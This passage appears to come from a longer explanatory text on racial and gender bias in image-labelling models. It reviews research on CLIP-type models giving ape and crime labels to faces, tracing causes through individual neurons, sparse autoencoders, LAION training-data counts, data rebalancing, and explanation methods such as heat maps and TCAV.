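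The researchers used several methods to find out what a neuron responds to. They searched a large collection for the pictures that activated it most. They also started from an image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make the neuron fire more strongly, which produces a sort of caricature of what it detects. Because CLIP can recognize written words, they made images of English words and looked for the ones that activated the neuron. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to have one understandable subject and another 18% to have several unrelated ones. One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to his written name, and to spiders.

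The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading idea of what it responds to. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues therefore collected hundreds of pictures at every level of activation and had a person sort them without knowing the levels. One neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names from East Africa, but at medium levels, which are far more common, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity.

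The neuron that OpenAI says "fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas" is number 1257 in RN50x4. The company's announcement describes it in one sentence, without counts or activation levels, so it isn't clear whether the neuron responds equally to both, or strongly to gorillas and weakly to people. Goh and colleagues found many neurons that respond to a region, including its wildlife and the faces of its people, and this might be one of them. If so, the link would come from captions about central Africa rather than from any visual likeness, and would need a different fix. Nobody has published evidence for this explanation.

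How much does such a neuron matter for the label? Roughly speaking, the neuron adds its activation times a weight to each label's score, as in an ordinary classifier, but in CLIP the label's text determines the weight. What decides between two labels is the difference:

effect on the gap = activation × (weight for "gorilla" − weight for "person")

The invented scores from the beginning were 4.2 for "gorilla" and 4.0 for "person". If the neuron's activation is 2 and its weights are 0.5 for "gorilla" and 0.3 for "person", it adds 1.0 to the first score and 0.6 to the second. Without it the scores would be 3.2 and 3.4, so "person" would score higher. If both weights are 0.5, switching the neuron off lowers both scores by 1.0, and "gorilla" still scores higher. The neuron responds to the same pictures in both cases, but it causes the error only in the first.

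| Claim about neuron 1257 | What would test it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to dark-skinned people and to gorillas | Looking at pictures across all levels of activation | OpenAI reports the response, without figures |
| It raises the score of "gorilla" on pictures of people | Changing its activation and measuring the scores | No published test |
| Removing it would cure the error | Switching it off, relabelling many faces, and checking that gorillas are still recognised | No published test |

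Goh and colleagues tested some emotion neurons by feeding the model a blank image and raising one neuron's activation by hand, and the score of the matching emotion word went up. They also used neurons to predict the model's mistakes. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so they wrote dollar signs across 1,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, and 36% of the labels changed to "piggy bank". This is good evidence that the neuron's response to dollar signs matters, although the dollar signs also affect other neurons.

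OpenAI released the parameters of RN50x4, so anyone could run the missing tests on neuron 1257. Even a clear result would not explain the FairFace figures, because Agarwal and colleagues used a different version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, which has its own neurons. ViT-L/14 may contain a similar feature, or it may produce wrong labels in some other way.

### Meta's test with ImageNet's labels

Three years later, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024) measured insulting labels using a list written for another purpose. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, they added "people" and "face" to ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories. They classed twenty of the labels as harmful when applied to a person: eighteen apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". They used 26,358 faces cropped from videos of 5,567 paid or volunteer participants in seven countries, who had reported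 their own age and gender.

A prediction counted as harmful if at least three of the model's top five labels were on that list.

| Model | Darkest skin | Lighter skin | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.9% | 21.6% | 3.4 | 51 points |
| BLIP-2 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 6.6 | 38 points |

The rates for the darkest skin are far higher than the 14.4% for Black faces in the FairFace test, probably mainly because of the label list and the rule for counting harmful labels. ImageNet's categories include almost no people. Even if "people" and "face" are the top two labels, three others must follow, and a monkey's face looks more like a human face than a teapot does. A result of "people", "face" and three monkeys counts as harmful, although an app that displayed only the top label would label the face correctly. The label list doesn't explain the gap between skin tones, however, since it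 was the same for everyone.

BLIP-2, a newer model that does better than CLIP on standard tests, gave harmful labels to both groups less often, and the difference between the groups shrank in percentage points. A dark-skinned user would therefore be better off with BLIP-2. Hazirbas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such progress does not reduce the disparity, because the ratio between the groups' rates is larger for BLIP-2. The larger versions of CLIP did not produce harmful labels consistently more often than the smaller ones, but they gave those labels higher probabilities, so a probability threshold would filter out fewer of them.

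For 245 participants (about 4.4%), every video got a harmful result, so bad light or an odd angle in a single video can't be the explanation. Face masks and glasses lowered the rate considerably, and the researchers suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose. That may be right, but ImageNet also has categories for masks and sunglasses. Those labels could take places in the top five that monkey labels would otherwise have filled, much as "child" displaced "criminal". Repeating the count without the mask and sunglasses categories would distinguish between the two explanations.

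### Splitting an embedding into cleaner features

Since 2021, researchers looking for biased features have moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second model that rewrites an embedding, such as CLIP's row of 512 numbers for a picture, as a much longer row that consists mostly of zeros. It then tries to rebuild the embedding from that row:

features = ReLU(*W* × (embedding − *b*))

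rebuilt embedding = *D* × features + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights *W* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to keep the rebuilt embedding close to the original while using few active features. If gorillas and dark-skinned people seldom appear in the same pictures, giving each their own feature may be the way to do this with the fewest active features. This works only if CLIP's embeddings already differ in a way that the autoencoder can use, because it cannot separate two things that CLIP has merged completely.

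In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) rebuilt CLIP's embeddings almost exactly with 80% of the features at zero, and named more than 120 features. Switching features off is a harder test. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on faces and looked for features active on nearly all pictures of one group but not on those of other groups. They set the strongest of these to zero, rebuilt the embeddings, and searched the pictures with phrases about occupations, activities and character. They measured skew, which is zero when the top 1,000 results contain every group equally.

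The experiment has a useful control, which is to switch off random features:

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Switching off the race or age features reduced the matching skew far more than switching off random features did. Gender skew was about 19 before the team used the autoencoder, and it fell to 10.5 with the gender features off, but it also fell to 10.6 with random features off. Nearly all of the improvement came from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder, which loses information. Switching off the age features also raised the race skew from 57.6 to 63.0.

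The lost information matters for other tasks. With only the rebuilt embeddings, CLIP's accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. A blend of 60% rebuilt and 40% original embeddings kept accuracy at 97.5%, but with that blend the race features reduced race skew only to 55.8, compared with 61.0 for random features.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with photographs of celebrities in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*. Setting gender features to zero roughly halved the gender imbalance in search results, but it also lowered performance at recognising hair colour. For the group on which the model did worst, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing. When they chose the features by the more standard method of training a simple classifier to predict gender from them, the imbalance more than doubled on average. They got better results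 by using the features only to find a direction for gender and subtracting part of it from the original embedding, much as Balakrishnan and colleagues had separated hair from gender in invented faces. This reduced the imbalance by about 30% and kept the hair-colour score at 0.752.

These difficulties may arise partly because CLIP spreads information about people over much of the embedding. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the 100 of the embedding's 512 numbers that were most useful for predicting race. A simple classifier could still identify race 70.9% of the time, compared with 71.4% before. They also report that the 100 most useful numbers for different attributes overlap. Gender and race shared 37, well above the 20 or so expected by chance, but age and race shared exactly 20, which is no evidence of entanglement.

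Removing whole directions worked better. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict race, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process on what remained. After they removed five directions, race could be predicted only 27.5% of the time (guessing would give 14.3%), while predictions of gender and age were nearly as accurate as before. After ten, accuracy for race fell to 19.1%, but accuracy for gender also fell, from 94.7% to 68.3%. These results make it doubtful that removing a single neuron would have stopped CLIP from giving insulting labels, although Zhao and colleagues studied a different version of CLIP from the one with neuron 1257, and a later stage of the model.

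Other researchers change the label's embedding and leave the picture's alone. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, give every feature of a text two scores between 0 and 1, one for how relevant it is to the content and one for how specific it is to a social group. They multiply the feature by

(1 + content score − bias score)²

A feature with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 2.9 times as strong, and one with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 shrinks to 16% of its original strength. Applying this reweighting to the word "criminal" should weaken the features that tie the label to one ethnic group, but it can't restore a distinction that is missing from the picture's embedding.

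The version with bias scores needs a list of the groups concerned. Such methods generally require someone to identify the bias and put it into words, according to *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026). In a test with two biases at once, recent methods did worse than an ordinary classifier trained on the biased embeddings, even when given the correct names of the biases. The paper's own method starts from pairs of pictures that have different labels but lie very close together in the embedding. Such pairs almost always share some spurious signal. A search for them might have turned up photographs of people close to photographs of gorillas before any user saw the label.

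### A bias traced to two layers

In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough search for a cause inside a model. They studied SteerViT, a newer system that marks the part of a picture that a phrase describes. They showed it grids of four people who differed only in race, and moved each person through all four positions. SteerViT picked the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog", and 9.2 points more often for crime words than for occupations. When the phrase was "the man" and all four people were women, it picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time.

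The crime result seems to contradict the FairFace test, in which White faces got the most crime labels, but both can be right because the studies used different methods and models. Agarwal and colleagues compared labels for each face, so a face could be labeled "criminal" because "White man" fit it badly. Azizi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different faces for the same word.

The evidence about the monkey label is weaker than the evidence about crime labels. The 12.8-point difference comes from synthetic pictures. On real faces from FairFace, the difference was about 3 points, and it could be zero after accounting for the choice of words. The effect disappeared when "monkey" was used instead of "the monkey".

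Four other current systems, including CLIPSeg (which builds on CLIP), SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, showed no preference for Black people when given crime words. Offensive associations with race are therefore not inevitable in models of this kind. However, three of the four showed stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than SteerViT.

SteerViT's makers built it by inserting six new layers into an existing vision model, so that the phrase could influence how the model processes the picture. Azizi and colleagues gave the last two of these layers a crime word and the other four the neutral phrase "the person". This reproduced 93% of the crime effect. When they did the reverse, 91% of it vanished. They then tried two repairs:

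| | Extra picks of the Black person for crime words | "The man" picks the Black woman | Accuracy at finding described objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.2 points | 75.6% | 82.6% |
| One of the two layers switched off | 0.5 points | 39.5% | 66.4% |
| New layers trained further | 1.4 points | 29.4% | 81.9% |
| No bias | 0 points | 25% | |

Switching off the layer nearly removed the crime effect but made the model perform much worse. The further training used grids of people and rewarded the model for spreading its choices evenly when a phrase gave no visible reason to choose anyone. It also taught the model to decline phrases such as "the criminal". This training removed the monkey effect on the synthetic pictures and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It worked less well on ordinary photographs of several people, where the crime effect started smaller and fell only from 2.6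 to 1.8 points.

These experiments show where in the model the phrase affects the choice of person, which nobody has shown for neuron 1257. They don't explain how the layers came to work that way. The makers trained the layers on 2.27 million phrases describing things in pictures, none of which contain the words "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist". The separate model that encodes the phrases also did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupations. Deleting insults from the training phrases, which worked for ImageNet's slurs, would therefore have changed nothing here.

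## The search for causes in LAION, an open training set

Azizi and colleagues traced a bias to two layers, but explaining how training put it there requires examining the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for CLIP, so researchers have turned to similar models trained on a public collection called LAION.

LAION is also the name of the non-profit group that publishes the collection. It took the material from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, where many images have "alt text", a short description for people who can't see them. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images with their captions, as many as OpenAI used for CLIP. LAION-2B-en, the English part of a later collection, lists 2.32 billion. An open-source project called OpenCLIP has trained CLIP-type models on both, so anyone can compare a model's mistakes with the pictures and captions it learned from. The comparison is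 imperfect because LAION publishes the images' web addresses, not the images, and some links stop working. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of the image-caption pairs in September 2022.

LAION also depends on OpenAI's model, because its makers used CLIP to remove captions unrelated to their pictures. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, or 0.28 for the larger collection. If CLIP gives a certain face and the word "criminal" a high similarity score, a picture of that face captioned with that word is more likely to pass the filter. Some of the associations in LAION may therefore come from CLIP as well as from the web.

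### More data and the label "criminal"

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, examined whether hateful content was more common in the larger collection. They ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en through a program that scores text as hateful, targeted or aggressive. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% of those from the larger one, a relative increase of 15%. The increase of "nearly 12%" in the paper's abstract is a more cautious figure, calculated from the top of the smaller collection's confidence interval to the bottom of the larger one's.

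Chance can't explain the increase, but it is only 46 more flagged captions per 100,000, and the flagging is imprecise. One caption that scored as aggressive was a joke asking readers to tell a man to burn his pants. The count did not single out race or crime, and it did not cover the pictures. Birhane and colleagues also point out that the larger collection had the looser CLIP filter, so its captions may be worse for a reason other than its size.

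The same paper tested one type of model trained on each collection, and *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. The test used 597 studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. The people pictured had stated their own race and gender. The labels were the seven offensive ones from OpenAI's test and one harmless one, "human being". The table gives the share of men whose top label was "criminal", first for models trained on LAION-400M and then for models trained on LAION-2B-en. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

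| | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% → 79.6% | 89.0% → 49.5% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% → 51.0% | 84.1% → 38.5% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White men | 89.2% → 33.3% | 62.6% → 26.9% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian men | 88.9% → 9.6% | 41.8% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.8% |

With more data, the rate in the large model rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, while in ViT-B-32 it fell by 20 and 47 points. The paper's abstract gives these changes as plain percentages, which makes the rise look smaller than it is, since the rate for Black men in the large model grew more than sixfold. Whether more data seemed to make this error worse or better would have depended on the size of the models tested.

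The abstract also reports that ape labels became less likely with more data, but they were close to zero in every model. The paper's breakdown shows a fall only in ViT-B-32, by 1.1 percentage points for Black men, 0.96 for Black women and 1.8 for Latina women, which amounts to one face in each group.

The breakdown also changes the meaning of the result for "criminal". In the large model, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men (the comparison here seems to use a slightly different version of the model), while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. Almost all of these men had an insulting label before and a different insulting label afterwards. Much the same happened in reverse to Black women in ViT-B-32, where "criminal" fell by 69 points and "suspicious person" rose by 62. Changes in the harmless label give a better idea of whether the models improved:

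| Change in "human being", in percentage points | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +10 | +31 | +1 |
| Black women | +8 | +34 | −15 |
| Latino men | +37 | +54 | +6 |
| Latina women | +46 | +55 | −41 |
| White men | +13 | +53 | −2 |
| White women | +3 | +51 | −56 |
| Asian men | +65 | +15 | +50 |
| Asian women | +33 | +18 | +11 |

By this measure, the small models improved for everyone. The large model got much worse for White and Latina women, somewhat worse for Black women, and better for Asian men. The shift among Black men matters because "criminal" is a worse thing to call someone than "suspicious person", but a small change in similarity can cause a shift between two such neighbouring labels.

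The models in each comparison differed in more than the number of training pairs. The larger collection had a looser filter. The large model trained on LAION-400M went through it about 32 times, for a total of 13 billion examples, while the file name of its counterpart indicates 32 billion examples and a different batch size. Birhane and colleagues list batch size and the number of passes among the factors they couldn't control. They also expect that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse some results. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so the label may fit every face badly. A photo of someone looking straight at the camera without smiling, in front of a plain background, also looks rather like a police mug shot. This could raise the rate of "criminal" for everyone, but it wouldn't by itself create the gap between groups.

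A model's size may also affect how strongly it picks up an association. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, summarises a 2022 experiment with ordinary classifiers. The classifiers exaggerated the biases in their data mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the correct label, and the exaggeration correlated with model capacity. A portrait shows skin colour but not a criminal record, so "criminal" would be a label at risk. That still wouldn't explain why the smaller CLIP-type models started out so much worse than the large one.

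Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much more strongly each model associates one group than another with pleasant rather than unpleasant words and pictures. The dataset predicted the strength of these associations, but the number of training pairs and the number of parameters did not. Models trained on datasets filtered for quality tended to show stronger associations.

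This finding fits the mixed results for LAION, but it is weaker evidence against quality filters than it seems. The analysis pooled tests on race, gender and age with tests on flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons. A model that learns its captions well should place flowers nearer to pleasant things, and the better models did so more strongly. Some of the extra "bias" from filtered data may therefore just reflect better learning. The version of the tests most like labelling a photograph compares pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, and there the average race effect was the reverse of the usual stereotype. Ghate and colleagues compared existing models, so the datasets may also have differed in ways that the analysis missed.

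### Counting who appears with crime words

If the composition of the data matters more than its size, the obvious next step is to count how often each group of people appears with each word, which is called their co-occurrence. Counting co-occurrences in LAION-400M requires knowing who is in each picture, and 400 million pictures are too many for people to look through.

Girrbach and colleagues used software to find and label the people in LAION's images. A detector drew boxes around 276.8 million people, and the researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with a unanimous label, and used them to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole collection. For race and ethnicity,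 they searched the captions for words, such as country names, linked to each of seven groups, and kept only boxes on which all three models agreed.

The gender labels seem good. The classifier agreed with the three models 97.2% of the time on a test set, and it never confused men with women in the 648 images that two people checked. Race is harder to label. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was only 0.654 between the two people. So the classifier did about as well as a third person would have, but people often disagree about somebody's race from a picture. More than half of the boxes got the label "unclear". About 28% of all boxes showed people who appeared White, roughly four times as many as showed people who appeared Black.

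The team then took 63 words related to crime, extending a list from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), and looked at the pictures whose captions contained them. For each group it computed

relative change = (group's share of pictures with crime words ÷ group's share of all pictures) − 1

A group that made up 8% of all pictures and 12% of those with crime words would have a relative change of +50%. The results were:

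| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

For men of all groups combined, the figure was +57%. Dividing 1.51 by 0.78 shows that a picture of a Black person was about twice as likely as a picture of a White person to have a crime word in its caption. A picture of a Middle Eastern person was about four times as likely as one of a White person. But because LAION has many more pictures of White people, it still had roughly two pictures of White people with crime words in their captions for every one of a Black person.

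A word in a caption may not describe the person in the picture. A caption about a murder, for example, may come with a photograph of the victim, a lawyer or an actor. A CLIP-type model could still learn to associate the word with the person, because it is trained to match the whole caption with the whole picture.

The team also used machine-written descriptions of the people to find the topics most typical of each group. These included basketball and football for Black men, and firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men. Stock and Cisse had guessed that their classifier linked Black people with basketball because Black people were rarer in ImageNet's other categories. LAION has the same kind of imbalance, which makes the guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it for ImageNet.

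The crime counts match some of the models' mistakes. Among men, the two small models trained on LAION-400M gave the label "criminal" most often to Black faces, then to Latino, White and Asian ones, which is close to the order in the table. But ViT-L-14, trained on the same pairs, gave it to 8.1% of White men and only 1.9% of Latino men. It also gave it to more Black women (21.2%) than Black men (12.4%), although crime words are associated with pictures of men. The counts are the same for all three models, so they can't explain these differences. The comparison also leaves out Middle Eastern people, the most heavily affected group, because the Chicago portraits have no category for them.

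### Predicting a model's gender bias from its data

Comparing four groups on one kind of label is a weak test, but for gender, Girrbach and colleagues had thousands of labels to compare. They started with lists of words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words in the larger list. For each word, they collected the pictures that had it in their captions and showed only men or only women. They used the share showing women as their measure of bias in the data.

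The bias in the model came from the similarities that CLIP computes between texts and pictures:

model bias for a word = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

If the data fully determined the model's bias in the simplest possible way, plotting one bias against the other would put all the words on a straight line. R² measures how close they come to it:

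R² = 1 − (squared errors left by the line ÷ squared errors left by always guessing the average)

If guessing the average bias for every word gives squared errors that add up to 100, and the line's squared errors add up to 29, R² is 0.71. It would be 1 if the line predicted every word's bias exactly and 0 if it did no better than the average.

R² was 0.57 and 0.64 with two sets of test pictures, and 0.71 with a third set taken from LAION itself. Twelve CLIP-type models gave similar results. Curved lines fitted only slightly better, raising R² by one to three points.

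These correlations are strong for such a crude measure, but they are easy to overinterpret. An R² of 0.71 means that the counts account for 71% of the variation *between words*, not that equal counts would remove 71% of the model's bias. Predictions based on the counts still have a typical error that is √0.29, or 54%, of what it would be without them. R² also doesn't depend on how steep the line is, so a model that doubled every imbalance in its data could have the same R² as one that halved it.

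A correlation of this kind can't identify the cause, as another result in the paper shows. The team made the same comparison for two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, using the share of women among the people it drew for each word. The counts from LAION-400M predicted these shares about as well (R² of 0.63 and 0.64), although Stable Diffusion had learned from parts of a different, larger LAION collection. The two collections probably have similar imbalances because both come from the web. Counts from almost any large sample of the web might therefore predict the bias of almost any model trained on another. The data may well be the cause in each case, but a good fit doesn't show which captions a model's maker would have to change. A model can also learn a bias indirectly. If "pilot" often appears with "captain", and "captain" with pictures of men, a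 model could link pilots with men even if pictures of pilots were balanced.

For race, which matters most for offensive labels, the same test was inconclusive. The researchers attribute this to how few pictures pair the words with people who are not White. If about 7% of the people in the pictures appear Black, a word with 100 pictures of one person each will come with about seven Black people. Chance alone would often make that four or ten, and the classifier will have put some people in the wrong group. Counts this small would predict the model's behaviour poorly even if the training data were its only cause, so the inconclusive result is not evidence against the data being the cause.

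### Changing the data and training again

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest in which entrants use the same training code and amount of computing, and compete only in choosing the data. They supplied a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, after removing pairs with obscene or threatening captions or sexually explicit images and blurring the faces that their software detected.

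Their best selection from this pool kept 1.4 billion pairs whose captions fitted the images closely, according to CLIP, and whose images resembled those in ImageNet. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it beat OpenAI's model of the same design by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet, using the same amount of computation. The team then repeated OpenAI's test for offensive labels on the FairFace portraits with two models, one trained on the best selection and the other on a differently filtered part of the pool plus four outside collections in which faces were not blurred.

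Neither model gave non-human labels to more than 0.1% of any group, whereas OpenAI's model had given them to 14.4% of Black faces. (In a second collection of portraits, the highest figure was 0.2%, for White people.) Gadre and colleagues tested the non-human labels and the crime labels separately, but that can't explain the drop, because taking "criminal" off the list can only make a model choose "gorilla" more often.

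Because the models had the same design and computing budget, the improvement most likely came from the different data. It is much less clear which difference in the data mattered. Face blurring is an unlikely explanation, since the model that also learned from unblurred pictures did about as well. LAION's makers did not blur faces, and the models trained on LAION hardly ever gave ape labels to the Chicago portraits, though those pictures were easier and the label list was different. The improvement may have come from removing threatening and obscene captions, from a closer match between captions and images, or from a different sample of the web. Gadre and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on their whole pool without selection, which would have been a useful control, but they report the face test only for their two best models. Running that test on all of these models, with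 the same faces and labels, would narrow down the explanations without new training.

Crime labels remained common, and the change of data altered which groups got them:

| FairFace group | Best selection from the pool | Pool plus outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
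| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

This is better evidence about cause than any count of captions, because the team chose the data and then trained the models. The rate for Southeast Asian faces nearly quintupled, and White faces went from having the highest rate to having the lowest. But the team trained only one model on each dataset, and the datasets differed in many ways. It is also unclear from the figures whether the second model associates Asian faces with crime or merely matches them poorly to the correct descriptions. It was worse than the first at telling White from non-White faces in FairFace (76.5% against 86.4%), so the second explanation is worth checking.

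Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, changed something much more specific. They trained over 150 models on captioned images from WebLI, Google's own web collection, before and after balancing it for gender and occupation. They distinguished two kinds of imbalance. The data have a representation bias if they show more men than women overall, and an association bias if an occupation is more common among one than the other:

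association bias = |share of men's pictures with the occupation − share of women's pictures with it|

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures of men, 90 of them pilots, and 5,000 pictures of women, 10 of them pilots. Pilots make up 1.8% of the men and 0.2% of the women, so the association bias is 1.6 percentage points. Removing 80 pictures of male pilots brings it almost to zero. The researchers used an algorithm to choose which pictures to remove for many occupations at once, and had to remove only about 10% of the data.

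Balancing reduced the models' bias but left most of it in place. In one experiment, a newer CLIP-type model was given a random picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which was, say, the nurse. The experiment measured the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that gap was largest.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
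|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points | 12% |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means choosing one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means choosing it about 65% of the time. That drop is far smaller than it would be if balancing the counts removed 60% or 70% of the bias, as an R² of 0.6 or 0.7 might suggest. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different data and models, and the bias for the most biased occupation may be unusually hard to reduce. Software also assigned the gender and occupation labels, and any mistakes it made would leave some imbalance in the data. Still, the study tested balancing directly, and the researchers call balancing "insufficient".

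The team attributes the remaining bias to indirect associations. A cockpit looks like a machine, and pictures of machines may go with men elsewhere in the data, so a model could link pilots with men even if half the pilots were women. The team tried to prevent this by also balancing objects such as computers and briefcases. The models then favoured men less in pictures that gave no clue to gender, but the link between gender and occupation was stronger than with the simpler balancing. The algorithm probably could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The experiment in the table included these extra objects, so the simpler balancing might have worked better in that experiment.

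A general preference for "man" over "woman" depended mostly on the data used last in training, and balancing the final 10% nearly corrected it. The link between gender and occupation changed only gradually, in proportion to how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. If links between race and crime change in the same gradual way, a short round of corrective training at the end will not remove them. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test race or insulting labels.

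*Position* still lists the quantitative link between imbalances in the data and bias in the model as an open problem in 2026. For the label "criminal", researchers could now test this link fairly directly using the annotations of LAION-400M. They could drop some of the pictures that pair Black or Middle Eastern people with crime words until the words were equally common for every group, drop the same number of random pictures from a second copy of the dataset, and train several models on each. The obstacle is the computing power required. A run at the smallest of DataComp's four scales takes four hours on a single graphics processor, but even the best model trained at that scale gets only about 10% of ImageNet right, so the labels it gives to faces would mean little. A run at the largest scale takes 81 hours on 512 processors, and the test would need several such runs.

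## Explanation methods tested on planted faults

Retraining a large model to test one suspicion can occupy hundreds of processors for days. Explanation methods, which are meant to show what a finished model relied on, need much less computation and often run within seconds. Researchers already use them to look for errors in models that assist doctors.

It is hard to know whether an explanation is correct. Suppose Google's engineers had made a heat map for one of Alciné's concert photographs, and it had highlighted the two faces. The label might have depended mainly on the faces, or the stage lighting might have mattered more. Nobody knew the real cause, so nobody could have checked whether the heat map was right.

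Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a fault. They change the training data so that the model learns a wrong association of their choosing, check that it has learned it, and then see whether the method reveals it. A method that misses planted faults probably won't do better on real ones, which tend to be subtler. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that finds planted faults may still miss these subtler ones.

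### How heat maps are computed

The simplest heat map uses a gradient, as training does, but this one measures how one label's score changes with each number in the picture:

heat = |change in the label's score ÷ tiny change in the pixel value|

A bright spot marks a place where a slight change would affect the score a lot. These maps usually look speckled, because the gradient can differ greatly between neighbouring pixels. *SmoothGrad* (2017) makes them smoother by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and averaging their maps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a small drawback: the result describes pictures close to the original slightly more than the original itself.

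The gradient can also miss a feature that is already fully present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score is twice the brightness of one pixel until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8, its gradient is 0, although it produced the whole score. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and turning it into the real picture in small steps:

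attribution = (value in the picture − value in the baseline) × average gradient along the way

In the example, the gradient is 2 from 0 to 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the average is 1.25 and the attribution is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference in score between the picture and the baseline. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5% of the exact value.

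A black baseline is awkward for studying skin colour because the formula multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its distance from black. With the same average gradient, a pixel value of 0.2 gets a quarter of the attribution of a value of 0.8, and a completely black pixel gets none. The map may therefore understate the role of dark skin even where the model relies on it.

All of these maps mark places in a picture without showing which property of a place mattered. If a map highlights a face, the reason could be the face's colour, shape or expression. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, says the method doesn't address interactions between pixels or the logic the network applies to them.

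### Testing a concept that people can name

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a property instead of a place. Their method is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", an investigator takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. (For one label, 30 pictures per concept were enough.)
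2. Run both sets through the model and record the outputs of one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. The direction at right angles to its boundary stands for "striped".
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the score for "zebra".

The result is a single number:

TCAV score = zebra pictures whose score would rise ÷ all zebra pictures

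If the score would rise for 90 of 100 pictures, the result is 0.9. Any set of pictures produces a direction, but the direction may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose results do not differ reliably from 0.5.

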